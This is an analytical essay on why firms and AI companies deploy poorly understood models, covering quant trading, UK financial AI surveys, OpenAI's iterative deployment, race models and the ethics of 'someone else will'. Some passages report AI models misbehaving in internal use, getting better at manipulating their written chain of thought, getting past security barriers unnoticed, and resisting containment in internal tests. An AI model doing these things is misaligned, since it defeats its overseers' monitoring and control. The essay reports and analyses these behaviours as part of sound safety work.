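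Many quants try to avoid the dilemma by keeping their models simple. Hansen found that they were particularly fond of Ockham's razor, the principle of not adding anything unnecessary. They wanted a "feel" for a learning algorithm, meaning a grasp of its basic logic and the ability to interpret its output, but did not expect to account for every detail.

Simplicity helps people notice when a model behaves strangely, and it limits how closely any one model can fit noise. It doesn't protect against trying too many models, since the thousand strategies in the example above could each have been a one-line rule.

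There is also an argument that simple models miss profits. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, whose abstract Jayakumar (2025) reproduces in *In praise of complicated investing strategies*, proves that simple models can severely understate how predictable market returns are. The better models in the proof have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than there are past observations. A model with exactly as many parameters as observations overfits, because only one setting fits the past perfectly and it tends to make wild forecasts. With many more parameters, countless settings fit equally well, and a suitable training method picks one with small values and therefore calmer forecasts. The paper also finds this benefit in US stock market data.

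Quants were still arguing publicly about this work in August 2025. If it is right, a rule against complex models makes predictions worse, and K031's managers may have lost accuracy this way. But the proof concerns how well a class of models can predict on average, so it cannot show whether a particular fund's model has found a real pattern, or whether next year's market will resemble the last ten years.

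Trading firms seem to be moving towards more complex models anyway. Cho's podcast describes a shift from simple linear models to deep neural networks. Borch's 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding* draws on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews. People at trading firms used to devise strategies and write them into programs, but some firms now build models that generate the strategies. Borch calls these systems "trading automatons" and describes them as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

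Firms that commit to such models may still want explanations. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) examines one trading firm's efforts to explain the predictions of its deep neural network. It describes the result as a kind of companionship, in which people partly thought of the machine in human terms and partly thought in machine-like terms themselves. This is quite different from the inspection that K031's managers seem to have had in mind. Someone who works with a network every day may well learn to recognise patterns in its behaviour. That familiarity could help in normal markets, but it would be least reliable in a situation new to both the person and the network.

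Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Borch led the project behind Hansen's article, co-wrote two of the other studies, and wrote the book. The agreement among these sources is therefore weaker confirmation than if separate teams had reached the same findings. The interviews also can't show whether the cautious firms did better than the committed ones, because none of the studies compared their returns.

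### Explanations that arrive afterwards

Svetlova and Arnoldi are outside that group, and their interviewees sounded less troubled. When asked which financial theories their algorithms contained, some seemed puzzled. One developer of AI systems at a large investment bank said he was a computer scientist, had never trained in finance or economics, and did not know the traditional models. Another interviewee had to try to recall what he had read as a graduate student. At one bank, the AI developers and the traditional quants worked in separate units, so neither knew much about the other's work.

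A quant may understand every step of a simple statistical rule but have no theory of why it makes money, so trading without a theory is different from trading with an opaque model. But a theory can help a firm judge whether a pattern will last, and without one the firm has to rely more on past results.

People still want stories about their models. One interviewee told Svetlova and Arnoldi that after a data-driven analysis, "people can take whatever economic intuition story they want from the results". Another had seen professionals invent explanations for correlations they could not account for, to make them seem more intuitive. Machine-learning engineers told Shankar and colleagues much the same.

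This creates a difficulty for K031's managers. They were right that a genuine explanation would help, because it gives a reason, independent of the backtest, to expect the pattern to continue. An explanation that someone makes up after seeing the results gives no such reason. If managers approve only models that come with a story, they may select for quants who are good at telling stories. One remedy would be to test a prediction of the explanation that nobody has checked yet. For instance, if a model supposedly profits from slow reactions to earnings reports, it should make less money on companies that many analysts follow closely.

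Software for explaining models solves only part of the problem. One interviewee described models for predicting loan defaults that list "length of employment" as a factor in a refusal. The applicant cannot tell whether the model counted the job as too short, suggesting a risk of dismissal, or too long, suggesting poor prospects of a pay rise. Svetlova and Arnoldi conclude that such methods identify which inputs mattered but do not reveal causes.

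A developer of an AI trading product gave a more cynical reason for relying on opaque output. He said, somewhat sarcastically, that if such products complied with regulations, compliance would often be the excuse traders needed to rely on them heavily. This is the "responsibility elsewhere" reason, with the regulator in place of the client. It would be a poor reason even if every product complied, because approval of a product's general design is no evidence that its forecasts are right this month. But the developer was predicting what other people would do, and Svetlova and Arnoldi did not observe any traders doing this.

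Some interviewees were more cautious. Some began with factors from established financial research and used AI only to group them. One bank employee's division had tried to build AI models for credit decisions, given up, and gone back to systems of written rules. Svetlova and Arnoldi still expect indifference to theory to prevail, partly because relying on a model's output is faster and easier than questioning it. This is an informed guess, since it is based on 22 interviews spread over many kinds of finance.

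### What firms tell the regulators

Surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cover more firms but use much blunter questions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms, of which 75% were already using AI. Among those using it or planning to within three years, 34% reported "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used and 46% only "partial understanding".

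The Bank of England attributes the gap largely to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less well than their own, so the gap does not necessarily mean that most firms run black boxes. A bank may fail to understand an ordinary model because the supplier won't reveal how it works. A better contract could fix that, but it would not have helped anyone understand K031's model.

The 34% figure may also overstate how many firms understand their models, because firms assessed themselves and nobody tested them. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method for explaining their models, but the most popular methods only estimate how much each input contributes. A borrower refused because of "length of employment" would still not know why it counted against them. But many of the systems in the survey were much simpler than deep neural networks, and a firm that used only these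 simpler systems could reasonably claim to understand them.

The next edition, published in October 2026, separated AI that firms had developed themselves from AI supplied by other companies. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of their own AI, by their own account, against 24% for AI from other companies. For AI from other companies, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Yet such systems made up 53% of those that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. The regulated firms remain responsible for checking what they buy, so they are increasingly answerable for systems they know mainly from what suppliers tell them.

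Firms have been more cautious about what they let AI do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

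These figures seem to conflict with Borch's account of trading automatons, probably because they describe different things. The survey's autonomy figures concern agents, and few of its respondents are likely to be specialist trading firms like those Borch studied. A specialised trading model can do little except place orders, and its owner can cap their size in advance. An agent that reads documents, writes code and sends payments can fail in many more ways, and a year of good results would cover a smaller share of them.

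## What AI companies say in public when they release models

A company that opens a general-purpose model to the public knows much less about how it will be used than a bank that decides in advance which payments an agent may make. OpenAI has repeatedly admitted this uncertainty since 2019. Its main public argument for releasing models anyway is "iterative deployment", releasing stronger models step by step and learning from each one. The argument combines two of the eight reasons, "learning from use" and "time to adapt", which depend on different premises, so evidence for one may not support the other.

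### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a version about 8% of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, or misuse it in ways nobody could yet anticipate. OpenAI called the decision to withhold it an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It said other researchers could build an equivalent, but the delay would give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

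In May the company adopted what it called staged release. It would publish a larger version of the model every few months, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out. This differs from a staged rollout, which gives the same model to more users at each stage. Anyone could download each version, so the company could not roll one back, but the early versions were less capable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The two reasons therefore already appeared together in 2019.

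Four research organisations studied the full GPT-2 model before its release, and OpenAI reported some early findings in August 2019. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Detection methods for machine-written text were a little over 90% accurate, and OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Such high accuracy matters because most text is genuine. If 1% of a million articles are synthetic and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will correctly flag 9,500 articles and wrongly flag 49,500.

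OpenAI learned all this before it released the full model to the public that November. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions had given it the confidence to release the full one.

Such a plan works only while the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and meant to publish the weights (the trained numbers) later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked them after 12 days, and that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years.

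### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, which let customers' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's own machines. The company could watch how people used it and cut them off. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. It then stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not foreseen some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common. It also found that academic tests often missed the risks it saw in practice.

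They could have learned some of this from a smaller trial, and in one case they did. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. In a pilot study of longer answers, staff found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. They came to think short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

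Spam is harder to detect in a trial with a few carefully chosen customers, because they will probably include no spammers. A small trial is also likely to miss rare abuses. A trial of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly reveal an abuse that turns up in one conversation in a thousand, but it has only a 1% chance of revealing one that turns up in one in a million.

But GPT-3 began as a private trial. OpenAI kept a waiting list and dropped it only after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. Much of what the company learned in those two years must have come while it still controlled who could join. This is good evidence for starting small and widening access as the defences improve, but much weaker evidence for opening a new model to everybody at once.

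More recently, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what the company learned from using a model internally without releasing it. The model could work on its own for very long periods. Staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened its monitoring and then restored limited access.

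The company concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This is reasonable, but the faults appeared when its own employees used the system, so finding them did not require involving the public. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi similarly separates open from closed iterative deployment, and argues that a developer can responsibly take more risks with a closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong.

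### When lessons carry over to the next model

OpenAI admitted most plainly in 2023, in a passage it repeated in its 2024 comment, that despite extensive testing it could not predict all the good uses people would find for its technology or all the ways they would abuse it, because "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The medical chatbot study and the engineers' interviews support this.

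The admission explains why a company might learn something from a release. But the release makes the next model safer only if the company notices the failures, keeps the harm small while it learns, finds lessons that still apply to the next model, and is willing to stop. In thezvi's view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

Failures may be getting harder to notice. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's chief scientist reported in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that this method was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, and they can do more without writing any.

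How well lessons from one model apply to the next depends on how fast models change. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at all mental tasks) to arrive in a sudden leap, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, OpenAI argued, people can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

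Gradual progress doesn't guarantee this, however. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a security barrier on each attempt, and stops after 10 attempts. It will get through in about 1% of tasks. Testers who watch 50 of these tasks have a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed, and may conclude that the barrier is sound. If later models make 100 attempts and then 1,000, they will get through in about 10% and 63% of tasks. The testers' conclusion would then be badly wrong, even though the models have only become steadily more persistent.

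Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ a lot from anything it had released before. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three, if development continues on its current path. A company could still divide such a jump into many small releases, but it would have less time to learn from each.

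OpenAI included a similar warning in the March 2025 statement, describing lessons from earlier models or other training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This sensible qualification weakens "learning from use" as a reason for release, because experience with one model can reveal a fault and suggest a test for the next, but it cannot show that the next model is safe.

### Who adapts, and how quickly

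"Time to adapt" works only if people outside the company notice what a new model can do and change their laws, security or habits in response. They also have to finish making these changes before the next big improvement, and the changes have to remain useful once it arrives.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked on how little daily life had changed after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass for a person. It added that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. If most people misunderstood what the newest systems could do, three years of access to ChatGPT had done little to prepare them, even if society had adapted so smoothly that nobody noticed.

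A release can also leave society less time to prepare for later models. Thezvi thinks the launch of ChatGPT set off a huge increase in spending on AI. Suppose society needs five years to prepare for a model that is six years away. An early release might draw enough attention to cut the preparation to four years. But if it also attracted enough investment to bring the model forward to three years away, society would no longer have enough time.

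Some kinds of preparation don't require a public release. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that developers could give the operators of critical infrastructure early access, so that they could improve their defences before everyone else got the model. It compared this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the people responsible have had time to fix it.

Other changes probably need wide experience. People may not learn to distrust convincing fakes until they have seen a few, and a demonstration to officials won't teach them. This supports letting many people use a model whose mistakes are mostly harmless, but it is a poor reason to release one that could do serious damage while they learn.

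A company that releases a model both to learn from its use and to let society adapt has to reconcile these reasons. Learning from use is safest with a few closely watched users, but social adaptation may require millions of users.

### Brundage's objection

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI presented GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking. The company said it had treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it had expected a sudden leap to AGI.

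Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write both the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 lessons, soon objected. He was not against iterative deployment, and Nolan reported that he praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was fully consistent with its current philosophy.

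He also objected to where the passage placed the burden of proof. He felt it treated concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping". He considered this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

Brundage is mostly right about the history. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave misuse and the need for discussion as reasons for holding GPT-2 back, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. In 2024, a year before the disputed statement, OpenAI gave much the same account as Brundage. But he makes the original plan sound tidier than it was. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. As MIT Technology Review reported, it revised its position in May and moved to staged release.

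A simple calculation shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose waiting costs D, and releasing now has a probability p of causing a harm H that waiting would prevent. Waiting is worthwhile when

p × H > D.

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, a probability of harm above 1% justifies waiting. A company that required proof of danger before delaying would release the model even if that probability were 50%. The caution over GPT-2 wasn't shown to be a mistake when the model turned out to be fairly harmless, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that insurance was a waste of money. Thezvi likewise argues that the worries look silly only in hindsight.

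OpenAI did not explicitly adopt the rule Brundage feared. Elsewhere in the same statement, it wrote that the best time to act is before risks have fully materialised. It also expected it might have to restrict some future models to trusted users, or release only tools that a model had made. These positions are hard to reconcile with its account of GPT-2, where it attributes precaution to a mistaken theory.

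OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it seems to have edited the passage. In the version Thezvi quotes, the company "didn't release" GPT-2 and its caution was "disproportionate". The current text uses "initially didn't release" and "outsized" instead, which is a little more accurate but still ties the caution to the idea of a sudden leap.

### Leaders who say they do not understand their models

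Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". He says researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot fully describe how the whole model works. He adds that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments and that the results sometimes surprise the company.

Leaders at other companies have made similar admissions and drawn different conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an April 2025 essay that people were right to worry that developers did not understand their own creations. He called for much faster progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thought people could steer the technology but not halt it, and he did not propose to stop releasing models until interpretability research succeeded. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a similar admission on television in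 2023 and added that nobody fully understands the human mind either.

After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely with a reporter in February 2023, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said that such behaviour would have been impossible to discover in a laboratory. Meta warned developers who downloaded its Llama 2 model that year that its outputs could not be predicted, and told them to do their own safety testing before deploying it. Scott was arguing that companies learn how a system behaves from its use, while Meta was making developers responsible for safety. Meta's position is harder to defend, because it had published the weights and could not withdraw them if a developer skipped the tests.

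These admissions may be less trustworthy than they seem, because a warning about an AI model can serve the company's interests by advertising the model. Nolan recalls that some critics in 2019 suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt to make the model seem more powerful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

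Companies' public statements about a release are good evidence of the reasons they are prepared to defend, because senior people usually choose the words carefully and anyone can quote them later. The statements are sometimes also evidence of facts that only insiders know, such as the decline in chain-of-thought monitoring. They are much weaker evidence that a particular release was safe, since the company gains from saying so and outsiders can seldom check.

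Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially restricted the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Three days later it published Pachocki's essay, in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found this an odd statement from the head of research at the company releasing models fastest.

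The essay and the release are compatible, because a company can sell a finished model and still slow down work on the next. Pachocki also considered Astra significantly better aligned than an earlier OpenAI model. But the delay was short, so it shows only that OpenAI was willing to wait a few weeks.

### What employees say

Staff have been blunter, at least when speaking anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

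Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Mills does not say how many employees hold these views, and worried people have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. But the sources had less to gain from reassuring investors than their employers did, and some of their concerns match what senior people have said publicly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". That month Fortune (2026) reported one insider's view that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure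 and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Employees and executives therefore agree on much of the danger. They disagree more about whether the companies will hold back when doing so becomes expensive. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Some of his staff seem to doubt that it will.

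OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility covered training and its own use of models as well as release.

Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most alarming incidents, and companies already rely on such models for real work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding and other tasks. The company had no plans to release it.

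If companies keep their strongest models internal, developers can still learn from how their own employees use them, but everyone else will have less chance to adapt. The public will learn what the models can do mainly through their results or through accidents. Companies could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The 2021 survey of foundation models proposed that a neutral board choose those researchers, so that they would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

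## Arguments from competition, delay and other things we do not understand

Insiders have told journalists that AI companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Anthropic gives much the same reason in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, which explains how they should behave and why. The company writes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls building it anyway "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than developers who care less about safety.

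This bet might justify building frontier models without justifying the release of any particular one. A company could train a strong model, use it for safety research and never sell it. To justify a release, the company also has to argue either that it needs customers' money to stay at the frontier or, as in the "competition" reason, that holding back would achieve nothing because a rival would soon release something similar.

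### How two sensible firms can both release too early

Suppose firms A and B have each finished a model and can release it now or test it for six more months. The market is worth 100, and they split it equally if they release at the same time. If one releases first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each early release also costs both firms 20, because an accident with either model would bring regulation and public distrust on the whole industry. The table gives A's result first.

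| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A releases early | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If firm B waits, firm A gets 60 by releasing early and 50 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 10 by releasing early and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 10 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm can truthfully say that it would have done worse by waiting while the other released.

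The result depends on who pays for accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe development is slower and costs more, but only developers who skip safety risk a setback. Suppose the law similarly made each firm pay the full 40 for its own early release and nothing for the other's. A firm that released early alone would get 80 − 40, or 40, which is less than the 50 it would get if both waited. If the other firm released early, waiting would bring 20 and releasing early too would bring only 10. Both firms would therefore wait, even though an early release does as much damage as before. A company that cites competition as its reason for releasing early thus has a good reason to support liability for its own accidents.

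Liability can't do much about a catastrophe that ruins everyone, including the firm that ought to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how such a harm can drop out of each side's calculation altogether. A simple version uses W for the value of being first, L for the value of being second, p for the chance that a hasty release causes a catastrophe, and D for the cost of the catastrophe to each side. If the rival is certain to release anyway, then

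going first is worth (1 − p)W − pD,
going second is worth (1 − p)L − pD.

The difference is (1 − p)(W − L), and D has disappeared. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse wouldn't change the decision.

But D disappears only because the rival is certain to release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AGI race, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Suppose that in the example above, B will release early if A does, but has a probability q of waiting if A waits. Then A gets 10 from releasing early and an average of 50q from waiting, so waiting is better if q is above 20%. If an early release could also cause a catastrophe, an even smaller q might be enough, because A's waiting would have some chance of preventing it.

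### Racing to the precipice

In the two-firm example, each firm can only choose whether to release early or late. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

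A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team has also added ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

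s = μ / (e × n),

with s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. When μ and e are both 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
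|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity always raises the risk, and so does a greater reward for cutting corners. More teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

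Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, at least if they can't make agreements. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions. More recent work points the other way for firms that can make agreements. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and found that hidden capabilities made a slower common pace harder to sustain. These results are compatible, because a firm is unlikely to agree to slow down if it can't tell whether its rival is slowing down too.

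None of these percentages estimates the actual danger, since nobody knows μ or e for real AI companies. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts every team equally. These assumptions might fit a race to build AI that could transform the world, but they fit an ordinary chatbot release poorly, because several companies will still share the market afterwards.

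### How much delay a leader can afford

When the teams in the model know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by making its AI less safe than the leader's by at least Δ, and beyond a certain point it would rather lose. The leader's safety settles at Δ/e, or at 1 if that is smaller. Suppose complete precautions take six months longer than none. A leader that is three months ahead then has Δ = 0.5. It takes half of the precautions if e = 1, and all of them if e = 0.5.

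A lead of three months is fairly realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with downloadable weights trailed the best models by about that long on average. Such a lead would cover a delay like the one Anthropic announced for a training run in November 2026, which was at least six weeks, but it wouldn't cover a year of testing. A company whose closest rival is another leading lab may be only weeks ahead. These comparisons use public models, though, and companies can be further ahead or behind with models they haven't released.

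A firm that holds back a release can keep developing the model, so it may lose sales without losing its technical lead. Even if a rival releases an equally dangerous model three months later, holding back prevents three months of harm and gives everyone else three more months to prepare, which makes "someone else will do it" a much weaker excuse.

None of this shows that having a careful developer in the lead makes the world safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The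 premise that somebody will release it is therefore probably true, but a careful developer who releases it for that reason raises the chance to 100%.

A careful company in the lead would have to use its position to influence the others, such as by inventing safety methods that they adopt or persuading governments to set rules for everyone. That is possible, but it assumes the company has influence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its restraint would influence nobody.

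### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover noticed that a hired killer could give the same excuse. He also found that people who judge actions by their consequences, as he did, have trouble answering it. According to Pomona College's course notes on the paper, *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover's view is that an action isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but that many actions that seem to make no difference do make one.

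Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to notice one person's share. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They begin to feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. They leave satisfied that they have done no harm, since nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

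He contrasted such cases with elections, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. AI releases include both kinds of case. If somebody has already published the weights of a model that can help design a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But if ten companies each shorten their testing by a week because the others have, each has helped make less testing normal in the industry. A company that blames its competitors for this is still responsible for its share, as each of the bandits was.

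Glover replied to the scientist mainly by pointing to side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful, and a refusal on principle may slightly change what colleagues think of the work. One who accepts can still campaign against chemical weapons but will look like a hypocrite. Side effects can also reinforce themselves in what Glover called spirals, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell it too.

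He conceded that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might be right to take the work, but many more people would notice what someone like Bertrand Russell did. The leading AI companies are much more like Russell, because journalists, governments and rivals follow their releases closely. The companies best placed to make the competition argument in public are therefore also those whose restraint is most likely to change what others do. A small start-up that builds a product on a widely available model could make the same argument with more justification.

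Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job in order to work as slowly as possible without getting fired. He warned that the habit of bad faith might spread to the rest of the scientist's life. A lab that joins a race to make it safer faces a similar danger, though it isn't deceiving an employer. Years of competing for customers may change what its staff consider careful.

### The price of waiting for a better car

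Rosekind, then the chief American regulator of road safety, made the argument from delay at a symposium in 2016. More than 35,000 people had died on American roads the year before, and he asked how many more lives the country might lose if it waited for perfect self-driving cars.

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares a policy of allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND, the research organisation behind the study, describes two of its 500 scenarios in a summary, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

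In the first scenario, people can buy cars that are 10% safer in 2020. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report's finding that it also saved more lives in the short run in nearly all of them.

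About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of the miles would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 185 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 26,640. By this rough calculation, the number of lives saved depends mainly on how soon the cars become both good and common, and very little on how safe they are at first.

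The same arithmetic can justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than people. If cars that were 10% more dangerous drove 5% of the miles, they would kill an extra 185 people a year, but this harm would still be small compared with the benefit of better cars if it were the only way to get them. Those 185 people might reasonably ask why they should die for that benefit. Requiring cars to be at least slightly safer than people from the start avoids extra deaths on average, but the cars may still kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed.

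The model also assumes that cars improve faster once people are using them, because they learn from the miles they drive. In the first scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, while in the second nobody can buy such cars until 2040. If a company could reach the same standard by 2025 with small fleets and trained safety drivers, most of the harm from waiting would disappear. Kalra's husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.

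Kalra thought the right answer probably lay somewhere between the two policies, not in releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She worried that one crash could provoke a backlash and stop the whole industry. She also pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

### What Waymo and Cruise showed

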